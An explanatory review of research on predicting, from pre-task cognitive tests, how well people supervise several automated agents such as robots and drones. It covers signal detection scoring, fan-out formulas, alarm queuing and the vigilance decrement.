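# Predicting from cognitive tests how well a person will monitor several automated agents

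## Monitoring several automated agents, and how to score it

An operator who supervises four robots does very little driving, because the robots follow planned routes and avoid collisions themselves. The operator watches video from all four, works out when one has a problem, and steps in. People do similar work with drones, with the automation in cockpits and process plants, and now with AI programs that write code or carry out office tasks. Some people catch most of the failures and others miss many, so psychologists and engineers have asked whether tests taken beforehand, especially tests of attention, can predict who will do well. The answer depends a good deal on how good performance is defined.

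Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes simulated the four-robot case and described it in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). Forty people each ran two missions of about half an hour, searching the robots' video for ten armed insurgents among some 600 civilians. One of the two missions also included 600 friendly soldiers, who carried weapons too. Meanwhile, participants changed the robots' routes when something new came up on the map, reset four gauges when they drifted out of range, and typed answers to a recorded question every 30 seconds. A software agent, RoboLeader, proposed new routes, which the operator could accept with a click or redraw. Each mission produced six different scores per person, and the scores did not all agree.

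### The operator's two jobs

Researchers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a 1984 workshop report for the U.S. National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

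Once the automation is running, the operator has fewer tasks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that designers leave the operator two general kinds of task, which are to monitor that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced. These draw on different abilities. Taking over requires a picture of what the process has been doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has no such preparation. A person can therefore be quick to notice trouble but poor at fixing it, and a single score for both will not show which one the person did poorly.

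Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer weighs more factors than a person could, and weighs them faster, nobody can check its decisions rule by rule as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. In a simulation, the researcher can score monitoring because they planted the failures, but in real work there may be no reliable record of which decisions were wrong, and without one nobody can count how many the operator caught. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, list the usual problems of people who have moved from doing a task to supervising it: they lose track of the system's state, rely too heavily on automation that rarely fails, and grow less vigilant.

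How much the operator must do depends on the degree of automation. Engineers often use a ten-level scale by Sheridan and William Verplank, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without consulting anybody. Later writers distinguished four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. The simulated robots steered around obstacles unaided, and RoboLeader chose new routes but needed the operator's consent to use them. Finding insurgents was not automated.

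Automation can fail in two ways. A miss is a failure to act or warn when something has happened, and a false alarm is a needless action or warning. Chen and Barnes gave each operator a RoboLeader with one of these faults, at one of two levels of reliability. The less reliable false-alarm version proposed a new route for all five events that called for one, but also proposed four new routes when nothing had happened. The less reliable miss-prone version responded to two of the ten events that called for a new route. The researchers labelled both versions 60% reliable. The miss-prone version reaches that figure only if one also counts ten uneventful occasions on which it rightly proposed nothing, which makes 12 correct out of 20.

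Chen and Barnes cite earlier findings that frequent false alarms make operators respond less to alerts (lower compliance), while frequent misses make them less willing to assume that all is well when no alert comes (lower reliance). In the simulation, an operator with false-alarm-prone advice could check each proposal against the map, where only real events had icons. An operator with miss-prone advice had to keep scanning the map for new icons.

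### A test, a criterion and a correlation

Predicting who will monitor well requires two scores for each person. The pre-task measure is a test or questionnaire that the person completes before monitoring begins. The criterion is the score of monitoring performance that the test is meant to predict. The correlation between the two, r, describes how closely they follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no such relation. Psychologists call r a validity coefficient when it is used this way. Its square, r², is the share of the variance in the criterion that the test scores account for.

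In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory article, participants took two tests of spatial ability before training. In the first experiment, with 30 people and either four or eight robots, the combined test score correlated at r = .448 with how often a person clicked on a robot's small video image to enlarge it. Spatial ability therefore accounted for about 20% of the variance in clicking (r² = .20). In the second experiment, r was .33, or about 11% of the variance.

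These figures are less impressive for an individual than for a group. With r = .448, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test should click about 0.45 standard deviations more than average, but the typical error of that forecast is still √(1 − .20), or 89%, of what it would be without the test. However large the correlation, an employer can use it to predict only the criterion it was calculated from, which here is clicking. A person could enlarge every video and still overlook the man with the rifle.

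Researchers have not settled on a standard way to score how well a person monitors several automated agents. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) considered 188 articles and concluded that the field had no agreed set of benchmark measures. They sorted the measures they found into those of the human, the machine and the team. This division becomes awkward when the score is for a mission that the human and the machines carried out together.

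### Failures caught and sound actions stopped

The most direct criterion is the hit rate, the share of failures that a person catches. But an operator could get a perfect hit rate by halting every agent every few seconds, and would get no work done. So the score also has to include false interventions, in which the operator stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

Signal detection theory treats the two rates together. Suppose that each action by an agent gives the operator some impression that something is wrong, and that the operator intervenes whenever this impression passes a threshold. Failures give a stronger impression on average than sound actions do, but the two overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from failures and the average impression from sound actions, in standard deviations. The position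 of the threshold is given by c, which the theory calls the "criterion" (unrelated to the criterion that a test predicts). At c = 0 the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, and a positive c means that the person is reluctant to intervene.

With H for the hit rate and F for the rate of false interventions, and on the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

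c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve.

In an invented example, monitor A catches 16 of 20 failures and wrongly stops 8 of 80 sound actions. Its hit rate (H) is .80 (z = 0.842) and its false-alarm rate (F) is .10 (z = −1.282). Monitor B stops actions less readily, with H = .60 (z = 0.253) and F = .02 (z = −2.054).

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
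|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .80 | .60 |
| False intervention rate | .10 | .02 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Threshold c | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Failures missed, per 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Sound actions stopped, per 80 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Correct decisions overall | 88% | about 90% |

B distinguishes failures from sound actions slightly better than A and makes more correct decisions overall, but misses twice as many failures. A makes four fewer misses and 6.4 more false interventions, so A is the better hire if one missed failure does more harm than about 1.6 false interventions. That seems likely for a robot driving towards a hostile area, but it may not hold for an agent whose work is easy to redo and disruptive to interrupt.

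Another reason to keep d′ and c apart is that an instruction can change a person's readiness to interrupt (c) much more easily than their ability to tell good from bad (d′). If B kept the same sensitivity but adopted A's threshold, the formulas give a hit rate of about .82 and a false intervention rate of about .085, both better than A's. A supervisor might get that change by telling B to step in sooner. A test that predicts hit rate could be measuring either the ability or the readiness.

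The comparison assumes that the four rates are the monitors' true rates. If they came from a single session with 20 failures and 80 sound actions, the difference in d′, which is less than 0.2, would be only about a third of its standard error, too small to justify ranking the two monitors. When agents act continuously, there may also be no natural count of sound actions. Half an hour of uneventful driving could be one sound action or a thousand. The researcher has to divide the time into occasions, and F depends on how this is done, just as the 60% label on the miss-prone RoboLeader depended on counting uneventful moments. This affects comparisons between studies more than comparisons among people who all ran the same missions.

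### When failures are rare

Good automation seldom fails, so the hit rate is a noisy score. Suppose a person's true hit rate is .80 and five failures occur during the session. The standard error of the observed hit rate is √(.80 × .20 / 5), or about .18. This person has roughly a one-in-three chance of catching all five failures and a one-in-four chance of catching three or fewer. A colleague whose true rate is .60, which is much worse in practice, will still equal or beat this person about 36% of the time.

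Noise of this size weakens any correlation with a test. If operators' true hit rates average .80 with a standard deviation of .10, the variance of their true rates is .01. Sampling only five failures per person adds about .03, so three quarters of the variance in observed scores is due to chance. A test that correlates at .50 with the true hit rate would then correlate at only about .25 with the observed one, and the variance explained would drop from 25% to 6%. With fifty failures per person, the correlation would be about .44. Measurement error in the test lowers the correlation further, so the test's reliability matters too. A weak correlation in a study with only a few failures per person is therefore not enough to tell whether the test is useless or a better study would find a strong correlation.

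Planting more failures makes the score more reliable, but it also changes the task. An operator who expects a failure every few minutes is doing a different job from one who may wait all week. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will then stop trusting the system. It is therefore hard to get a reliable score from a short session if the task has to resemble the real one.

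### Response time, awareness and workload

Some scores don't require an agent to fail, or they use many small observations instead of a few large ones. The simplest is response time. In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory simulation, operators had to press a reset button whenever a gauge passed its upper or lower limit, and average response times ranged from about 2.9 to 4.5 seconds across conditions. Time is a finer measure than a count, since two people who both catch every event can still differ by a second or more. But an average of recorded times omits the events a person missed. Someone who answers half the events in two seconds will look better than someone who answers nearly all of them in four, unless the researcher assigns a long time to each missed event or reports the misses alongside the average. Response time also doesn't measure whether the response was right. Pressing the button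 was the only correct response to a gauge, but there are many possible responses to a robot on a bad route, and a hasty one may be worse than none.

Awareness questions measure what a person knows before acting. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what will probably follow. To measure it, researchers stop the simulation without warning and question the operator. The best-known version of this method is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Chen and Barnes blanked the screen five times in each mission. They asked operators, for example, to mark on an empty map the areas that the robots had already searched, or to say which robot was closest to a given place. In their first experiment, without RoboLeader's help, people answered 46% of such questions correctly with four robots and 27% with eight.

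These questions can reveal poor monitoring even when nothing fails. But they don't measure whether the person would have acted on the knowledge, and they interrupt the work being measured. Small numbers are also still a problem, because with five questions per mission, each one is worth 20 percentage points. The score also depends on what the researcher thinks is worth knowing. An operator who ignores which robot is closest to a landmark and attends only to the one that is stuck might be setting priorities well.

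In the second experiment, two reasonable criteria gave opposite results. Averaged over the two levels of reliability and the two levels of visual clutter, operators with false-alarm-prone advice found about 84% of the insurgents, while those with miss-prone advice found 59%. But the miss-prone group answered more of the awareness questions correctly, about 35% compared with 20%. Chen and Barnes think that miss-prone advice forced people to keep looking at the map, so they learned where things were but had less time for the video. They recorded no eye movements, so this is an inference from the scores. The reversal is also between groups using different automation, so it does not prove that individuals who find many targets have poor awareness. Still, researchers who report only one of the two scores may disagree about which kind of bad advice is worse, depending on which score they choose.

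Workload is a less direct measure of performance. Most studies measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in straight after the task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, and the ratings are combined into a score, usually out of 100. In the first experiment the average score rose from 64.3 with four robots to 69.3 with eight, but it was not significantly lower for operators who had help from RoboLeader. Those operators finished their missions in 20.7 minutes on average, against 23.8 without it, but found no more targets.

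A workload rating is a weak criterion for predicting who monitors well. An operator may give a low rating because everything is under control or because they haven't noticed that two robots are stuck. Chen and Barnes found that people who rated their own attentional control highly also reported lower workload, but both measures are self-reports, so part of the link may be a general habit of describing oneself as coping. Ratings are more useful alongside a performance score, where they can show that two people who caught the same number of failures needed very different amounts of effort, and that one of them may have no capacity to monitor a fifth robot.

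### The mission score

An organisation that runs robots may care more about whether the mission succeeded than about any of this. Crandall and Cummings (2007) scored mission success in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze in eight minutes. The maze then "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. To collect an object, the operator sent a robot to it, found a named city on a map of the United States (a stand-in for identifying a target in video) and sent the robot out of the maze. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

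A formula like this contains value judgments. This one valued a robot the same as an object, and Crandall and Cummings point out that the best team size depends on that exchange rate. It also counted every object equally, however deep in the maze it lay. Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, but they tended to bring out the deeper ones, so the count understated their work.

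The score also mixes the operator's skill with the quality of the robots' pathfinding. The robots in the maze chose their own paths by weighing a known route against the chance of a shorter, unexplored one, and users sometimes found the results frustrating enough to redraw the paths. With better pathfinding, the same operator would probably score higher without any gain in skill. This is tolerable within one experiment, where everybody has the same robots, but it becomes a problem when the finding is applied elsewhere. A test that predicts mission scores when the robots choose bad routes might be predicting patience with those routes, and could be of little use when the routes are good.

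Crandall and Cummings doubted that any single measure would be enough and set three requirements for a set of measures. The set should contain key performance parameters, which are measurable parts of the work that indicate how well the whole team performs. It should identify the limits of both the human and the robots in the team. It should also have predictive power, so that measurements under a few conditions allow estimates for untested ones, such as a larger team. They mean predictions about systems, so a measure could accurately forecast how a typical operator will do with eight robots without helping to choose between two applicants.

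Their example of a key performance parameter comes from a conference paper on the same kind of maze experiment, again with twelve people. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) correlated each person's average time to find a city on the map with that person's mission score. The paper prints the result as r = −717, evidently a slip for −.717. Faster searchers scored higher, and search time would account for about half of the variance in scores. With only twelve people, a conventional 95% interval is wide, running from about −.24 to −.92. More importantly, the city search was part of the mission and took time away from directing robots. A designer can use the correlation to see which part of the job to speed up, but it is not evidence that a test completed beforehand would have picked out the high scorers, because search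 time was measured only during the mission.

To separate the human contribution from the machine's, Crandall and Cummings divided their measures into three classes. Interaction efficiency is how well the operator and one robot work together while the operator is attending to it. Neglect efficiency is how well a robot does when the operator is busy elsewhere. Attention allocation efficiency is how well the operator divides attention among the robots, and it is the closest of the three to the skill that a test of attention control should predict. To measure it, Crandall and Cummings estimated how often people turned to the robot that a near-optimal strategy would have chosen at that moment. Finding that strategy required simulating how each robot performs with and without human attention, so the measure takes a lot of work and is only as good as the simulation. In the maze study, people's choices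 matched the near-optimal strategy less often as the number of robots grew.

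## How many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents each person supervises in a study affects whether a test can predict their scores. Nearly everybody may cope with two robots or fail with fifty, and then scores would hardly differ, so no test could predict them. Engineers estimate a workable number with a formula called fan-out, which *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) traces to a 2005 paper led by Jacob Crandall.

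### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to return it to an acceptable state. The employer chooses what counts as acceptable, and a stricter standard gives a shorter neglect time for the same robot.

Suppose that NT is 60 seconds and IT is 15 seconds. The operator spends 15 seconds on one robot and leaves it, and it will need attention again in 60 seconds. Meanwhile the operator has time for 60/15 = 4 other robots. Counting the one they started with, that makes five:

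fan-out = NT/IT + 1

In practice a robot that needs help often has to wait for it. The revised formula adds this waiting time, WT, to the cost of each interaction:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of 15 seconds, each robot in effect takes 30 seconds of the operator's time, and the number of robots the operator can supervise drops from five to three. The table adds a slower operator and robots that can run alone for ten minutes. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

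| | NT (s) | IT (s) | WT (s) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster operator | 60 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Faster operator, with a wait | 60 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Slower operator | 60 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Faster operator, more autonomous robots | 600 | 15 | 0 | 41 |
| Slower operator, more autonomous robots | 600 | 20 | 0 | 31 |

Individual differences could affect fan-out in several ways. Some people handle each robot faster, which shortens IT, and some notice sooner that a robot needs them, which shortens WT. A person who gives better instructions might lengthen NT. Fan-out alone won't show which of these is responsible, because an operator who takes 5 seconds to notice a robot and 15 seconds to handle it also manages four.

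Gartenberg and colleagues list three reasons a robot waits: the operator is deciding what to do, is attending to the wrong thing, or is busy with robots ahead in the queue. Attention control seems most likely to affect the time lost to attending to the wrong thing. If so, a test of attention control should predict that delay better than it predicts fan-out as a whole.

### What the formula leaves out

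According to the formula, adding robots beyond the limit neither increases nor reduces the total work done. If the faster operator adds a sixth robot and serves all six in strict rotation, each round lasts 90 seconds and each robot stands idle for 15 of them, so the six robots together do the work of five.

Real operators can do worse than that. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010), 16 people ran the maze mission described earlier with two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising, so the best scores came with four to six. Anyone with eight robots could have left two outside the maze, but only three people did. Most sent too many in and then had to spend the last minute getting them out. Some people could manage more than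 six, and an employer would want a test to identify them.

The formula uses averages, as if the robots took turns to ask for help. Suppose five robots have the same average times as before (60 and 15 seconds), but the times vary at random, following exponential distributions. Standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of about 19 seconds per request, even though the operator is idle for a fifth of the time. With the slower operator, who takes 5 seconds longer to handle each request, the average wait is about 32 seconds. Counting both waiting and handling, each request then keeps a robot out of action for nearly 19 seconds longer.

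Measuring IT on one robot at a time also leaves out the time and effort of switching between robots. Wong and Seet (2017), in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, point out that a supervisor who turns to a different robot has to work out its situation again. The supervisor may also get the situation wrong. They cite an operator in a rescue-robot competition who didn't realise that the robot's camera was pointing off-centre, a mistake that wasted more than half of the team's running time. That operator had only one robot to track, and keeping track of several is harder.

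The formula also treats all requests as equally important. An operator may be right to save one robot heading for a hazard and ignore four that have stopped safely, but fan-out does not measure how well the operator chooses.

Fan-out also doesn't reflect what the operator was doing a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and people reported its colour and rated their workload. They tended to give higher ratings after a small drop in swarm size than when the size had stayed the same, and the same or lower ratings after a small increase. When the size changed by eight drones, these workload differences largely disappeared, but people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. The differences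 were modest, and the paper gives standard errors without significance tests, so the pattern is tentative. It suggests that researchers who vary the number of agents should also vary the order.

### Showing every alarm, or one at a time

If robots can report their own faults, the operator no longer has to look for them. An engineer can then treat the operator as a server with a queue, and might raise fan-out by controlling the order of requests instead of finding better operators. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested this idea. Participants looked for victims in a simulated office building through the robots' cameras. When a robot failed, they had to steer it by hand to the next point on its route.

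In the first experiment, 30 people each completed three 15-minute sessions with six robots. One session had no alarms, one had a panel listing every failed robot, and one had a panel showing only the oldest unresolved failure until the operator dealt with it. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. Failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds per session for attention with the full list, 1,120 seconds with one alarm at a time and 1,210 seconds with no alarms. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. People found about the same number of victims in all three sessions and gave similar workload ratings.

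The second experiment used eight robots, another 30 people and failures that took different amounts of time to repair. Lewis and colleagues compared showing the full list of alarms with showing one alarm at a time, either oldest first or quickest repair first. In queueing theory, doing the quickest job first gets the most jobs done, so showing the quickest repair first should have worked best.

| Average per session | Full list | Quickest repair first | Oldest first |
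|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but never marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

People with the full list resolved at least as many failures as those who got the quickest repair first, but they overlooked more victims. The researchers think that choosing between robots took attention away from the cameras. The robots may also have passed more victims in the full-list sessions, because they travelled slightly further (321 metres, against 293 with the oldest first). However, the difference in distance was not significant, and the number of victims found was again about the same.

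Lewis and colleagues suggest two reasons why directing operators' attention helped less than predicted. Switching may be harder when someone else chooses the next robot, since operators who choose for themselves might pick one whose situation they already know. Operators may also have disagreed with the order and partly ignored it. But they reported more frustration with the full list than with either queue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they resented being directed.

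The disadvantage may not be general either. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) reports equivalent performance with the full list and the quickest-first queue, in a comparison that used automation of 90% and 50% reliability. More reliable automation helped people resolve more of the failures. If a display can choose the robot without worsening performance, skill at choosing matters less, and a test that predicts this skill will be less useful to the employer.

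### Computed advice on where to look

The maze researchers used simulation to estimate which robot an operator should attend to, and later tried giving operators the answer as advice. They built a model from the sessions of the 16 earlier participants and used it to set priorities for each of the eight minutes. In the last three minutes, for example, sending more robots into the maze had low priority. The model predicted that following these priorities would add nearly three points to the average score for teams of eight.

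Crandall and colleagues then had 12 new people each supervise eight robots using three versions of the interface. In one version people chose which robot to attend to, in another the computer highlighted its recommendations, and in the last they pressed "Next" and the computer chose. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .609) and were lowest when the computer chose. No three-point gain appeared, though an experiment with 12 people could easily have missed a small benefit.

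Much of the shortfall came from switching. People spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot when the computer chose it, partly because they had to work out what was happening there. Once the researchers put these longer times into the model, its predictions agreed with the results. People rated their workload lower when the computer chose, but eight of the 12 liked that version least. Eight preferred the highlighting, although they followed it only about 60% of the time. Without any advice, their choices matched the model's about 50% of the time, and random choices would have matched about 30%.

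Small changes could also make the predictions wrong. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city on the map from 20 seconds to 15, and the researchers had to correct the model for this before they could test it. According to the model, operators who search much faster or slower than average should also follow different priorities. Crandall and colleagues gave everyone the same advice, but an employer could in principle measure each person's search speed beforehand and tailor the advice to it.

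### Predicting overload during the task

Fan-out gives one number for a whole task. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted its components to predict, moment by moment, whether an operator was about to fail. Their operators supervised simulated drones that took damage if they flew through hazard areas. In the version that Gartenberg and colleagues describe, five drones flew in straight lines to their targets across a map with 18 hazards, one of which moved every four seconds. The operator had to reroute any drone heading for a hazard. At other times the operator had to find an object in a drone's photograph, and couldn't change routes until that was done.

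The model replaced each part of the formula with something a computer could measure during the task. For neglect time, it used the time from when a drone's path first crossed a hazard until the drone would reach it. For waiting due to misplaced attention, it used the time the operator took to look at the drone and the hazard, which an eye tracker recorded. For waiting in a queue, it used the number of times the operator's eyes settled on irrelevant objects. Every half second the computer calculated the probability of damage, and if the probability was high enough, the hazard flashed. Breslow and colleagues found that these warnings halved the rate of damage compared with no warnings.

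Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether the warnings' accuracy mattered by making a random hazard flash instead of the dangerous one. People made fewer errors with the accurate warnings, although part of the difference may be because the false warnings did harm. The researchers also tried a simpler warning that flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, wherever the operator was looking. This earlier warning led to more errors of memory and planning, as might happen when someone sees a problem, puts it off and forgets it. The model's later warning led to more errors of perception, where the person didn't see the problem in time.

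The model estimates when a person will fail, whereas a test taken beforehand estimates who will fail more often. Even someone with excellent attention control can be overloaded when three drones need rerouting at once. The model can respond to such moments, but only if the person is already doing the task in front of an eye tracker, so it can't help an employer choose between applicants. It could help validate a test, though, because the time each person takes to look at a threatened drone, averaged over a session, would give a criterion with many more observations than a count of damaged drones.

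A computer can also provide help when a person performs poorly. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle, and also had to notice when icons moved on a map. In one condition, an aid that recognised targets came on only if a person was missing too many of these movements. People noticed more movements and had lower workload in this condition than when the aid was always on, and both were better than no aid. Because such an aid gives the most help to those who are doing worst, it could narrow the differences between people that a test is supposed to predict.

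### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies this question in field exercises at U.S. Army urban training sites. The exercises were part of a programme run by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, and used a mixed swarm of ground and air vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the system as designed for one operator and up to 250 vehicles. According to Oregon State University, the commanders chose a "play" for the swarm, as a quarterback does in American football, and made minor adjustments rather than driving individual vehicles.

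The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, which had more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly demanding multi-day exercise. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Julie Adams says the workload estimate crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions.

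This is good evidence that a trained person can command 100 vehicles through plays. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because a low share of overloaded time doesn't show how many failures the commander missed. If several vehicles fail at once, the commander is likely to be overloaded at that moment, and those few minutes could matter more than the rest of the day. Other people may also be looking after the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme with five human roles, including a swarm operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health and support staff in the field. In a team like that, the ratio of one person to 100 vehicles applies to command and leaves out much of the other work.

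### Delivery-drone pilots

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) was a simulator study of working pilots, conducted with the drone-delivery company Wing. Seven pilots completed it, but the researchers had to discard one pilot's data because the simulator settings were wrong. The other six each supervised two simulated hours of deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. The first hour averaged 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the number of launch sites, and the second averaged 76. Both hours included encounters with crewed aircraft and a change to bad weather, after which the pilot was supposed to pause deliveries.

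The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload, the average was about 29 in every condition. They had expected much more from a computer model, in which the workload w of watching n drones grows with the logarithm of n:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here a is the workload from one drone, and r is the rate of growth, which the researchers set at 0.5. With that value, going from 30 drones to 76 adds about 17% to the monitoring workload. With the other tasks included, the model predicted an average workload of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload.

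The report overstates its results when it says they "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload, and many said that the start of the first session felt harder because they didn't know what to expect. Six pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. The average workload of 29 also doesn't show that a few pilots probably failed to notice a change in the weather. They had still not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them several minutes later.

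Before the first session, the pilots took two cognitive tests. Symmetry Span measures working memory capacity and, according to the report, how well a person can control their attention. Paper Folding measures how well a person can manipulate shapes in their mind. The pilots averaged 16.33 out of 24 on Symmetry Span and 4.33 out of 10 on Paper Folding. The workload analysis compares fleet sizes and events, but does not relate each pilot's test scores to their workload. With only six pilots, such a correlation would have been of little use. It would have to exceed .81 to be statistically significant, and an observed r of .50 would have a 95% interval from about −.52 to .93.

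### Why the numbers differ so much

The maze operators did best with four to six robots, while the Wing pilots showed no sign of overload with 76 drones. Much of the difference comes from autonomy. The maze robots needed a new destination and help with an object on every trip. Wing's drones fly their deliveries and deal with many unexpected events unaided, so their neglect time is close to the length of the flight.

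With the larger fleet, 54% of the pilots' eye fixations were on the display of crewed air traffic and only 19% were on Wing's own delivery display. When they decided to pause, they paused the whole system. More drones therefore added few decisions, and it makes more sense to describe the pilot as supervising one airspace than 76 agents.

This helps reconcile the Wing results with the older literature. Wong and Seet concluded that the number of robots usually affects a supervisor's workload more than anything else, and cited several experiments in which workload rose with team size. Using robots that steer themselves doesn't remove the problem if the person still has to inspect what each one produces. In the RoboLeader experiments, awareness was lower with eight self-steering robots than with four. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, because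 the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

The abilities that a test should measure probably also depend on how often the robots need help. When robots need help every minute, people who handle each one quickly have an advantage. When they almost never need help, the job is mostly noticing rare events, and people tend to get worse at this the longer they watch. A test that picks out the best maze operators could fail to pick out the delivery pilots who would notice a change in the weather.

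## How time on watch and reliance on automation affect monitoring

The best-known evidence that people get worse at monitoring the longer they do it comes from the Second World War. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the person watching had to report each skip. Only about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

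Some people watched for one hour and others for two. They missed many more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover during the rest of the watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. People who took a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. He warned one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then expect more signals. The warning made no difference. Having to listen for a telephone while they watched made another group worse overall, but they improved sharply when they were called after an hour and encouraged to try harder. It is unclear whether the encouragement or the interruption helped. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, count the call as an interruption and report that urging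 people to be attentive had no effect. Telling people how they were doing did reduce the decline.

### Why detections fall

One explanation for the decline in monitoring over time is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that watching is so dull that the mind wanders. A harder task should make the decline steeper if attention is running out, but shallower if people are bored. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments with each result. In some, the decline was steeper when the task was more demanding, and lack of sleep made this worse. In others, people did worse on an easy task than when they had two tasks at once, and they reported more wandering thoughts as the session went on.

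Both explanations could be right at different levels of demand. One study found a clear decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load, though a later attempt to replicate this failed. The idea is also hard to disprove, because researchers can fit almost any result to a curve that peaks in the middle unless they decide beforehand what counts as a moderate load.

The simplest version of the first explanation doesn't easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, because people whose attention has run out shouldn't recover when the phone rings. Rewards during a watch also briefly improve performance. The resource control theory explains these results better. According to this theory, people's capacity stays the same, but their minds wander by default and they gradually lose control over where that capacity goes. Hemmerich and colleagues say that researchers have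 not tested the theory extensively. The support they cite includes a small correlation between the decline in detection and a decline in cognitive control. Even if the theory is right, a test of attention control taken when people are fresh may not show how quickly they will lose that control.

People may also see the signals as well as ever but report fewer of them. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) stays the same while the threshold (c) rises, so hits and false alarms both fall. This could be because people at first expect more signals than there are, and respond less often as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supported this idea. Something similar might happen to a person who approves one harmless request after another from an AI agent.

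The first studies to separate sensitivity from the threshold had conflicting results. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the threshold rose during a watch and sensitivity did not change, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity declines only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his tests with sounds, sensitivity fell when people listened for a slightly louder tone among 30 tones a minute, but not among 15. It didn't fall at either speed when the signal was a tone within a burst of noise, which listeners could detect without remembering a standard. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity declined in most of them, including many of the kinds for which Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline.

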